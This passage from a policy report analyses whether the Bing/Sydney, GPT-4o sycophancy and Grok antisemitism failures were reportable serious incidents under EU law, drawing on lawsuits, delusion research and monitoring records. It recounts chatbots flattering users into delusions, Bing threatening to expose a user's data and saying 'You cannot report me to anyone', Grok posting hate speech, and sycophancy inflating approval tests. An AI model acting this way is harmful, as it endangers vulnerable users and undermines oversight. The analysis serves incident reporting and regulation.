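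A user's existing illness would not rule out a report, because the test is whether the harm would have taken the same form without the malfunction. If someone with bipolar disorder would have had a mild episode anyway, but a flattering chatbot helped make it severe enough to require a hospital stay, the chatbot indirectly caused that stay.

It is less clear whether many small harms can add up to a serious one. A footnote in the draft guidance tells companies to consider the "scale and scope" of harm when judging its seriousness, which suggests that they might. But the AI Act refers to serious harm to "a person's health", in the singular, which more naturally means that at least one person must be seriously harmed, however many others feel slightly worse.

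Bing does not meet this test on either reading. The worst recorded harm is Kevin Roose's night of poor sleep, and there is no sign of widespread milder harm.

### What users reported at the time

Users noticed the April update quickly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a Reddit forum, includes the viral reaction in its timeline of what the public knew about GPT-4o's sycophancy. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that many users complained the flattery made the model unusable.

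These complaints are good evidence that the flattery was widespread, but weak evidence about whether it harmed users. People who find a chatbot unusable tend to stop using it, and someone whose delusion it had confirmed might be more likely to thank it than to complain.

Serious harm could also take longer to appear than the roughly four days users had the full update. Someone who first discussed a delusion with ChatGPT during those days might not need hospital care until June, after more than a month of talking to the restored version.

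### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

On 6 November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, sued OpenAI in California state courts. *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (Silberling, 2025) reports that four of the suits concern suicides. The other three allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, which in some cases led to inpatient psychiatric care. If the allegations are true, all four deaths and at least some of the delusions would be serious enough for the EU definition.

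But the suits mostly concern GPT-4o as a whole. They allege that OpenAI released the model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", Fortune (2025) reported in November. A suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, in a murder-suicide also refers to the model's release in May 2024, Fortune (2025) reported in December.

The number of cases has grown considerably, and California's Judicial Council has combined many of them into one proceeding. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the proceeding in its *Case Update* as arising from OpenAI's "GPT-4o product". By 1 December 2026 the proceeding included 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The son of the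 family in that article died in April 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew the update.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would not show that ChatGPT had hurt nobody. Soelberg's estate also has a separate federal case. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed that case to continue alongside the state case over his mother's death. The ruling was about whether the two cases could run in parallel, not whether GPT-4o encouraged his delusions.

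Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states' examples of harm include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. A state might be able to prove that OpenAI made misleading claims without showing which version of a model harmed which person, so even a win might provide little evidence about the April update.

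The lawsuits make it likely that OpenAI would have had to report *something* about GPT-4o. A legal complaint that quotes a user's long conversations about suicide from shortly before their death would often meet the Code's standard of reasonable suspicion, even if OpenAI denied liability.

Many of these cases come from the United States. Article 73 requires incidents to be reported to the country where they occurred, which implies that it covers only incidents in the EU. Article 55 does not mention location, so it is unclear whether a death in California would have to be reported to the AI Office.

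### Research on sycophancy and delusions

Psychiatrists and computer scientists have begun to study how a chatbot might contribute to delusions. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a "provisional" mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and patterns of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

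*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to isolate the role of sycophancy by varying how sycophantic a simulated chatbot is. In the model, sycophancy can lead even an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary person who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, into a delusional spiral.

A simplified example shows how agreement can build confidence. Suppose a user thinks a strange idea has a 50% chance of being true and takes each of the chatbot's messages at face value. If each message seems twice as likely to appear when the idea is true as when it is false, five messages raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97% confidence. The user's reasoning is consistent, but the chatbot selects messages that agree with the user.

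The model shows that sycophancy could be enough to cause a spiral, but not how often this happens to real people. The same paper cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 real-world reports. These collections don't show how often it happens either, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

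In the clinical evidence, too, a chatbot's effects can be hard to separate from other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot described his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, and this idea became a large part of his delusions. Drugs are an obvious alternative explanation for his psychosis, though the drugs and the chatbot could both have contributed.

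*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* comes closer to measuring frequency. The researchers searched health records at a large US medical institution for cases in which a chatbot had made psychosis worse. They found such cases among 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about one in 7,700. The true figure could be much higher, because the search could only find cases where the patient's records mentioned the chatbot.

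Many of these cases came after GPT-4o's release, which fits the theory that its sycophancy was harmful. But the authors acknowledge that their study design cannot establish causation. They also suggest that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This comparison seems mistaken, because their figure is a share of patients already diagnosed with psychosis, while OpenAI's is a share of all ChatGPT users.

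None of this research isolates the effects of the April update. Researchers could compare the update with the previous version using tools such as *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviors linked to delusions. They would need OpenAI to give them access to both versions.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has much better data than outside researchers. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, noted that OpenAI's CEO had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The table combines these figures. Its last column shows how much less often the new version of GPT-5 gave undesired responses than GPT-4o did, as judged by clinicians.

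| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number at 800 million users | Reduction in undesired responses, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The numbers of users are large, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people in a crisis would have been in one without a chatbot. Some users appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warned that its detection system produces false positives and that the estimates "may change materially".

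The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence about the model itself, because the clinicians judged its responses rather than the users' symptoms. It suggests that GPT-4o handled these conversations substantially worse than its successor. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The comparison also doesn't show whether the April update was worse than the version of GPT-4o it replaced.

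### How large a four-day rise would have to be

If the update harmed many people, the number of users showing signs of psychosis or mania might have risen while it was live. OpenAI's October post gives no figures for April, but its estimates can be used to work out roughly how large a rise would have stood out. The calculation requires several assumptions:

- ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.07% of them showed these signs in a normal week, as in October. That makes 350,000 users.
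- OpenAI could have detected the signs in April as well as it did in October.
- Each of these users showed signs on only one day, and the days were equally busy. Four days would then normally include 200,000 of them.
- The update affected users for exactly four days, with no effect afterward.
- A rise stands out if it is more than twice the standard deviation of the weekly count, a measure of how much the count normally varies.

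If the count varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 590 users (the square root of 350,000), or less than 0.2% of the total, so even a small rise would stand out. But it probably varies much more because of holidays, news events and changes in who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published this variation, so the table uses three assumed values. The last column also assumes that half of the 350,000 users are false positives and that the update did not change the number of false positives.

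| Standard deviation of the weekly count | Extra users needed | Rise needed over the four days | Rise needed in genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,000 | 3.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 35,000 | 17.5% | 35% |
| 10% | 70,000 | 35% | 70% |

In the middle row, an update could cause almost 35,000 more people to show signs of psychosis or mania without making the weekly count look unusual. If one in 1,000 of them needed hospital care (an invented rate), there would be about 35 serious incidents under the EU definition, and the weekly statistics would not reveal them.

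OpenAI could detect a smaller rise by looking at shorter periods. If four-day counts also had a standard deviation of 5%, a rise of 10% over the four days would be enough to stand out, instead of 17.5%. OpenAI could also compare users who had received the update with those who had not, since the rollout took more than a day.

Even a perfect count of people showing signs of psychosis could miss some of the harm. If the update made existing delusions more severe, the count would not change. The count could also rise without anyone becoming ill, because a friendlier chatbot might lead more people to talk about symptoms they already had.

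OpenAI may not have been tracking these signs systematically in April 2025. It didn't say until October that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. If it still has the April conversations, it could apply its newer detection methods to them. The results would probably be the best available evidence on whether the update harmed users' mental health.

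### Reporting harm spread over many users

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting criteria can catch harm of this kind. They designed eight criteria that form a sequence of questions, such as what caused the harm, how severe it is and whether it crosses borders. The answers place an incident in one of three groups: "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if governments should share information about it, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

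They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, including a cyber-espionage campaign, sexualized deepfakes made with Grok, and psychological harm from chatbots. For each one, they asked which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied some of the facts to see when the result would change. They classified five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

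The psychological harm case relied heavily on OpenAI's October estimates. Gomez and colleagues found that individual conversations fell below their threshold and could not show whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The case reached "escalate" only because, under one of their criteria, incidents with a shared cause are assessed together. EU rules already require banks to group related IT failures, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in SB 53 or the AI Act.

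Gomez and colleagues' result depends partly on judgment. An incident normally has to reach level 4 on their severity scale to escalate on grounds of harm. The psychological harm reached only level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores. They also describe OpenAI's 0.07% figure as including suicidal ideation, but OpenAI counted suicidal planning separately, at 0.15%. Correcting this would strengthen their point about how many users were involved.

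They call this kind of harm a "standing condition", meaning that it is continuous and mostly mild, affects a large population, and has no clear beginning or end. The harm is not limited to ChatGPT. They cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000 and found that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

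If standing conditions were reportable, the duty to report them would never end. OpenAI could report every week that hundreds of thousands of users showed signs of a crisis, and officials would soon learn to ignore the reports. Gomez and colleagues accept this objection and propose reporting abnormal changes in a harm instead of its mere presence. Banks already treat fraud this way, setting a tolerance for the losses they always have and escalating only when losses exceed it.

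For chatbots, this would take three steps. Developers would first need common definitions, because OpenAI's "mental health emergencies" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" only partly overlap. They would then have to monitor these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, as they do now. Finally, someone would have to set the levels that require a report, such as a sudden spike, a sustained increase, or a rate above a fixed limit.

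This approach suits the April update fairly well because the update had a known start date, so OpenAI could have compared the following days with the weeks before. A large enough spike would have required a report even if nobody could prove that ChatGPT had made a particular user ill. But the spike would have had to exceed normal variation, and the calculation above suggests that tens of thousands of affected users could have gone unnoticed.

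Watching for spikes would work less well for the harms alleged in the lawsuits. If GPT-4o had been harming users since May 2024, that harm would already be part of the normal level by April 2025, so the developer would see nothing unusual. A fixed limit could catch it, but someone would have to decide how many users in crisis are acceptable. The right limit would also depend on who uses the chatbot, since one popular with people seeking emotional support would have a higher rate of users in crisis even if it helped them.

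The Code of Practice already provides a way to limit the number of reports. If several similar serious incidents occur within the reporting period, a company may cover them in its report on the first one, which it must then keep up to date. For GPT-4o, this could have produced one continuing record of harm linked to sycophancy instead of a separate report for each user. OpenAI would still have needed one known or suspected serious case to start that record.

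## Whether Grok's antisemitic posts infringed fundamental-rights obligations

Grok's antisemitic posts are not known to have physically hurt anyone. xAI would therefore have had to report them in the EU only if they led to "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", the outcome in Article 3(49)(c) of the AI Act. The posts probably do not meet this condition, particularly if the AI Office follows the narrow interpretation in the Commission's draft guidance, although there is a reasonable argument that they do, mainly under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

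Under this wording, Grok's failure must have led a person or company to breach an obligation that EU law imposes to protect a fundamental right. An offensive post is not enough by itself, even if it harms people's dignity.

An AI provider may have to report a breach of another company's obligations. In one of the European Commission's examples of a reportable infringement, recruitment software excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The employer has the duty not to discriminate against applicants, but the software's provider has to report. By the same reasoning, xAI might have had to report if Grok's failure led X to break the law.

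### Obligations that the posts might have infringed

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds including race, ethnic origin and religion. But it binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, and does not normally bind companies. The Court of Justice has allowed some exceptions. In *Egenberger* (2018), an organization linked to Germany's Protestant church had rejected a job applicant who belonged to no church, and the Court held that she could rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination even though the employer was private. These exceptions apply only in fields that EU law already covers, such as employment. A chatbot's remarks about Jews in general don't clearly fall in such a field, so the Charter alone probably bound neither xAI nor X.

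The EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia fits the content of the posts better. It requires member states to criminalize public incitement to hatred or violence against racial, religious and ethnic groups. They must also criminalize condoning or denying Nazi crimes in a way likely to incite hatred. Grok's recommendation of Hitler could plausibly meet that description.

The Framework Decision binds states, so any duty on xAI or X would come from the national criminal laws that implement it. Such a duty may still count. An employer's duty not to discriminate also comes largely from national laws that implement EU directives, and the Commission assumes in its recruitment example that this duty counts.

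Intent is a bigger problem, because the Framework Decision covers only intentional conduct. A chatbot cannot commit a crime, and xAI says nobody at the company knew that Grok was receiving the old instructions. A user who deliberately got Grok to praise Hitler might have committed an offense, but Grok made some of its Nazi references without being asked.

French prosecutors have treated a chatbot's output as a possible criminal matter. In February 2026, police searched X's Paris office as part of an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok as well as sexualized images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). However, Holocaust denial is a specific offense in France, and most of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were other kinds of abuse.

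Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, harassment counts as discrimination and does not require intent. The directive defines harassment as unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin that has the purpose *or effect* of violating a person's dignity and creating a hostile or degrading environment. It applies, through national law, to private companies that supply services to the public. A Jewish user who tagged Grok and received abuse about Jewish surnames might therefore argue that X had harassed them while supplying a service. The directive has no exemption for media content, unlike the EU's later directive on sex discrimination in services.

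This argument is stronger than it may first seem, but the Court of Justice does not appear to have applied the directive to anything like a chatbot's public posts. The definition also refers to the dignity of "a person", whereas many of the posts were about Jews as a group.

Data protection law is meant to protect a fundamental right, and it binds companies directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. Grok falsely accused a woman of celebrating children's deaths. It also inferred an account holder's ethnicity from a surname, and the GDPR restricts the use of data that reveal ethnic origin.

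Responsibility under the GDPR falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which could be X, xAI or both. In February 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation of X over Grok's sexualized images, the German broadcaster DW reported. In the July posts, though, Grok seems to have misused the data of only a few people. They were probably mostly in the United States, which may put them outside the GDPR, and the account with the Jewish surname appears to have been fake.

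### The Digital Services Act

The DSA gives the strongest argument for a report. It places special duties on "very large online platforms", those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" that come from their service and related systems, then take reasonable measures to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that a board of national regulators listed hate speech and discrimination among the most prominent recurring risks in November 2025.

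These duties bind X as a platform, not xAI as the provider of a model, which leaves open whether X had to assess Grok at all. EU officials told RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, that X appeared to regard Grok as a separate entity. The Commission takes a different view, describing Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X" in a press release that the technology site IT-Online reprinted.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that Grok comes in three variants and concluded that it is either part of X's own service or a related system. X should have assessed it in either case, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk.

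If Vergnolle is right, X probably infringed an obligation intended in part to protect fundamental rights. That wouldn't by itself make the posts a serious incident, because the incident has to *lead to* the infringement. X's failure to assess Grok came before the posts and would have been an infringement even without them. The posts were a result of poor risk management, or evidence of it.

The Commission's other cases suggest that it also sees DSA infringements this way. On 3 December 2026, it made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) bases the finding on how Meta assessed and reduced the risk across its first four annual reports, rather than on any particular advertisement.

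One could reply that a malfunction creates a new risk, so a platform that then does too little about it infringes the DSA *because of* the malfunction. This seems right in principle, and the argument would be strong for a chatbot that kept posting hate speech for weeks. It is weaker here because xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours after the code change.

The table sets out who is bound by each of the candidate obligations.

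| Source of the obligation | xAI as model provider | X as platform | Main obstacle for the July posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter's ban on discrimination | Probably not bound | Probably not bound | Rarely applies between private parties |
| 2008 Framework Decision | Bound only through national criminal law | Bound only through national criminal law | Covers only intentional conduct |
| Racial Equality Directive | Possibly bound through national law, if it supplies the service | Bound through national law | Untested for chatbots; protects the dignity of individuals |
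| GDPR | Bound if it decides how to use the data | Bound if it decides how to use the data | Few people affected, probably mostly outside the EU |
| Digital Services Act | Not bound | Bound | The infringement came before the posts |

### The Commission's interpretation

The other three outcomes in Article 3(49) require a death, serious harm or serious disruption, but the fundamental-rights outcome does not contain the word "serious". On a plain reading, any infringement is enough, including a single inaccurate statement about one person.

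The European Commission rejects that reading in its draft guidance on Article 73. It argues that the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights" should be read narrowly, because companies have to report only serious incidents and a broader reading would bring authorities many reports that required no action. Under the draft, companies would have to report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale".

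The Commission's aim is sensible, but it bases the threshold on an odd phrase. "Intended to protect fundamental rights" describes a rule's purpose, not how badly someone broke it. The term "serious incident" provides better support, as does a comparison with the OECD definitions that the guidance quotes. Under those definitions, any violation of human rights can make an event an "AI incident", but a "serious AI incident" requires a serious violation. The AI Act's wording is closer to the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident, and the Commission has in effect moved it toward the definition of a serious one.

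Its examples are all about systems that sort people and treat some of them worse:

- recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender;
- credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region;
- biometric identification that often misidentifies people from particular backgrounds;
- a power-supply system that systematically cuts electricity to low-income areas;
- a risk-scoring tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some people's premiums.

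None of them involves speech, perhaps because the guidance covers only high-risk systems.

The guidance also doesn't explain what "large scale" measures. It could mean the number of people whom Grok individually abused or accused, which was a handful in the July posts. It could also mean the number who could have read the posts, possibly millions because Grok replied in public on a very large platform, or the size of the group that the posts attacked. The Commission's examples suggest counting the people whom the system treated worse, which would favor xAI.

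The guidance is still a draft, so the threshold could change. The Commission consulted on it from 26 September to 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

The AI Office also has a practical reason to follow the guidance when it handles general-purpose models. Some providers now send their Article 73 reports directly to the office under the 2026 Digital Omnibus, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

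### Whether hateful output is enough

The best case for a report relies on the AI Act's text rather than the draft guidance. Article 3(49)(c) sets no minimum level of seriousness and covers incidents that lead "indirectly" to an infringement, including one by another company. Grok publicly posted abuse of Jews on a platform that had a legal duty to assess such risks and apparently had not done so. A regulator trying to protect fundamental rights would surely want to know about that, and a report would have been little burden to xAI.

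However, xAI could argue that offensive output does not infringe anything by itself. Article 3(49)(c) refers to the infringement of *obligations*, and the Charter protects freedom of expression, so a lot of hurtful speech is lawful. Anyone alleging an infringement has to identify the rule that the posts broke, and each candidate rule has a substantial gap.

The structure of the Act also favors xAI. The OECD's definitions include harm to "communities", which was one of the OECD's reasons for classifying the Grok episode as an incident, but the AI Act's list of harms has no equivalent. The Act calls harm to many people's shared interests a "widespread infringement", which can require a report under Article 73 within two days. But Article 55 does not mention widespread infringements, and according to the guidance, even under Article 73 they must also qualify as serious incidents.

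xAI probably would not have had to report the posts, though this is arguable. It would have had to report them if a court accepted the harassment argument under the Racial Equality Directive and the AI Office counted everyone who saw the posts. Neither step is absurd, but xAI could reasonably have doubted both.

### Why developers find the standard hard to apply

A developer can test how often a model produces hateful replies, but not how often those replies infringe a legal obligation, because infringement depends on facts outside the model. The same antisemitic sentence might be a crime if a person posts it in Germany, harassment if a service directs it at a Jewish customer, and no infringement in a private conversation with a researcher. Under the DSA, infringement also depends on the quality of another company's risk reports.

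DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes "broad industry criticism" of undefined or vague terms in the definition of a serious incident, which make it confusing to build a compliance process. The Commission's threshold reduces the number of reports but adds two more vague terms, "significantly" and "large scale".

The Commission has had about 17 months since the July posts, and the power to demand documents, but has not yet decided whether X infringed the DSA. It seems unreasonable to expect xAI to have answered the same question within the Code of Practice's 15 days.

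However, a company does not need a court's judgment before it reports. The Code's standard is reasonable suspicion, at least about whether the model's involvement led to the outcome, and it would make sense to apply the same standard to doubtful points of law. But xAI would then have had to tell the Commission that it suspected X, a company under the same control, of an infringement punishable by a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this would probably not have reassured xAI much.

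The American Action Forum raised the broader concern that legal liability for AI output could make developers hesitate to release models that mostly help users but sometimes make mistakes. This concern applies less to reporting, because a report alone imposes no penalty, but it is stronger if companies expect each report to start an investigation.

### What authorities did about Grok

The first official reactions were mostly about insults to politicians. American Action Forum reports that a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok for insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Islamic religious values. Poland said it would report Grok to the European Commission over vulgar comments about Polish politicians. Turkey is outside the EU, and neither complaint, as described, was about antisemitism. Both show that governments considered Grok's output serious, but they do little to establish whether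 it infringed EU rules on fundamental rights.

According to the press release reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok under the DSA on 19 September 2025, more than ten weeks after the antisemitic posts appeared. The request included questions about the posts. If xAI had been required to report them under the AI Act and had learned of them on 8 July, its report would have been due about eight weeks before the Commission's request.

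X replied, and the Commission later ordered it to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (VOI, *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026*). By then a larger scandal had begun. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to edit photos of real people into sexualized images. Vergnolle cites an estimate that these included at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

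The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before doing so. The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's recommender systems, which choose the posts that users see, to cover a switch to a system based on Grok.

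The investigation focuses on sexualized images, and the press release mentions the antisemitic posts from July only as background. The Commission could still consider the posts, since the investigation covers illegal content in general and hate speech can be illegal. But a decision against X might not mention them.

The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of the DSA, and the Commission had not announced a decision on Grok. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine X up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

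The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X under the DSA in December 2025 is separate from the Grok case. Pingen explains that the fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for infringements covered by that fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X and Musk are challenging the December decision in court, and the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced in September that the United States had applied to support them. A ruling in that case would not settle whether X had to assess Grok.

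### Bing's threats to expose personal information

The Bing chatbot also threatened to expose Marvin von Hagen's personal information, which involves his rights to privacy and data protection. Von Hagen is German, so the GDPR would be easier to apply to his case than to those of Grok's targets, and Microsoft would probably be responsible for how its search engine used his data.

But Bing did not carry out its threat to publish his personal data. It found accurate, public information about him and showed it to him, roughly as a search engine does when someone looks up their own name. The threat was alarming, but it is hard to identify an obligation that Microsoft infringed.

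The DSA would not have helped either, because the Commission did not designate Bing as a very large online search engine until 25 April 2023, according to Cnam's *Summary of the formal proceedings launched within the DSA framework*. That was more than two months after the threats. Even if Microsoft infringed von Hagen's rights, it would not have done so on a "large scale", so OpenAI almost certainly would not have had to report the infringement on this ground.

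## Who noticed the failures and what starts the reporting clock

Both laws count their reporting deadlines from when a company learns of an incident. For Bing, GPT-4o and Grok, the public record shows fairly clearly when users noticed the failures, but it is less complete on when the companies did.

### How each failure came to light

The earliest known complaint about Bing's chatbot came while Microsoft was testing it, more than two months before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had insulted her. When she warned it that she might report its behavior, it replied, "You cannot report me to anyone" (Mollman 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

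Gupta reported it, but nothing seems to have come of her complaint. Another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the users were talking about (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, wrote that Sydney had drawn no complaints of this kind during a year of tests in several markets. He later conceded that his team had overlooked some.

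Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, and Microsoft said that the tests in India used earlier models, but the replies closely resemble what users saw after the launch. Ordinary testers had apparently already discovered such behavior when Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Kevin Roose that it would be "impossible to discover in the lab", though he may be right about lab testing.

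Complaints appeared within days of the launch. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, collected several on 15 February, including a Reddit user's argument with the chatbot on about 12 February over whether the year was 2022. Microsoft published its first explanation that night, and Roose's column appeared the next morning, according to GeekWire. So the column didn't prompt the explanation, though Microsoft may already have known about Roose's conversation with the chatbot, since he had spoken to Scott for the column.

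OpenAI had mixed evidence about the GPT-4o update before releasing it. OpenAI wrote that its offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, "generally looked good". Its A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version, also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update. It then spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback, and concluded by 27 April 2025 that the model was not behaving as intended.

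Users were complaining over the same period, but they had less information. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, so someone who found ChatGPT oddly flattering that weekend could not easily tell that the model had changed.

Grok's replies were public, so anyone on X could see the failure. *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* quotes a reply from 6 July 2025 about "historical Jewish overrepresentation in studios", a day before the code change that xAI blamed. The worst posts came on 8 July. xAI says it observed them that morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. The company first acknowledged the problem publicly later that day. FOX 13 Seattle's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X* reported no statement from Musk or X's support team as of 3:30 p.m., but the Grok account had posted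 one by shortly after 6 p.m.

| | Bing | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks beforehand | Tests in India from late 2020; Microsoft missed complaints on its forum | Offline and A/B tests looked good; some expert testers felt the model was slightly off | xAI says it tests changes before release; results for this change unknown |
| First known outside signal | 23 November 2022, during tests; about 12 February 2023, after launch | User complaints before the rollback; date of the first unclear | Antisemitic reply on 6 July 2025; widespread notice on 8 July |
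| When the company knew | By 15 February 2023 at the latest | By 27 April 2025 | Morning of 8 July 2025, according to xAI |
| First public acknowledgement | 15 February 2023 | 29 April 2025 at the latest | Evening of 8 July 2025 |
| First general fix | 17 February 2023 | Late on 27 April 2025 | Afternoon of 8 July 2025 |

### Whether outsiders caught all three failures

Social media and the press, rather than the company's own monitoring, seem to have caught Grok's failures for the most part. This seems only partly true of Bing and is probably untrue of GPT-4o.

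OpenAI had internal warnings about the GPT-4o update both before and after its release. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, the company described the rollback as a response to "our finding" that the update was overly flattering. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives users more of the credit for noticing the problem. Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things.

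Microsoft relied on users to find Bing's problem, and some of them reported it on Microsoft's own forum. The company's logs were also detailed enough that, within about a week of launch, it could link the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft had the information to notice the problem earlier, but apparently nobody connected the complaints with the product that was about to launch.

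xAI's monitoring looks weakest. In May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, the company promised a "24/7 monitoring team" for bad answers that its automated systems missed, as Gizmodo reported. Less than two months later, Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office. A filter for slurs might have missed this if the trope was "every damn time", a phrase Grok used about Jewish surnames, because the words themselves are ordinary. But a sudden burst of nearly identical replies should be easy to detect.

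xAI has also given slightly different accounts of how it found out. In its later explanation, it wrote that it "observed undesired responses", and that its technical staff monitor the bot with significant help from user feedback. On the evening of 8 July, however, the Grok account wrote that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). That sounds more like a company that learned of the problem from others. DW reported that X users and the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that fights antisemitism, had complained before the statement.

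Public attention also made Grok's failure worse. NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust, and that Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, wrote that "incredible things are happening". xAI said it disabled the bot because of "increased abusive usage". A monitoring team could have prevented much of this by catching the first few posts.

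A safer conclusion is that testing before release failed in all three cases. Microsoft and OpenAI both placed some weight on average user approval, which is a poor way to find this kind of failure. A week after launch, Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's answers were positive. If 1% of the rated answers had been hostile and users had disliked every one, the approval rate would have fallen by at most one percentage point. Approval was even less suitable for GPT-4o because flattery can raise it, so a more sycophantic model could have done better on the A/B test.

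These three cases can't show how often monitoring works. They are well known because outsiders saw them. If OpenAI's testers had persuaded the company to hold back the April update, few people outside OpenAI would have heard of it.

### What "discovering" and "becoming aware" mean

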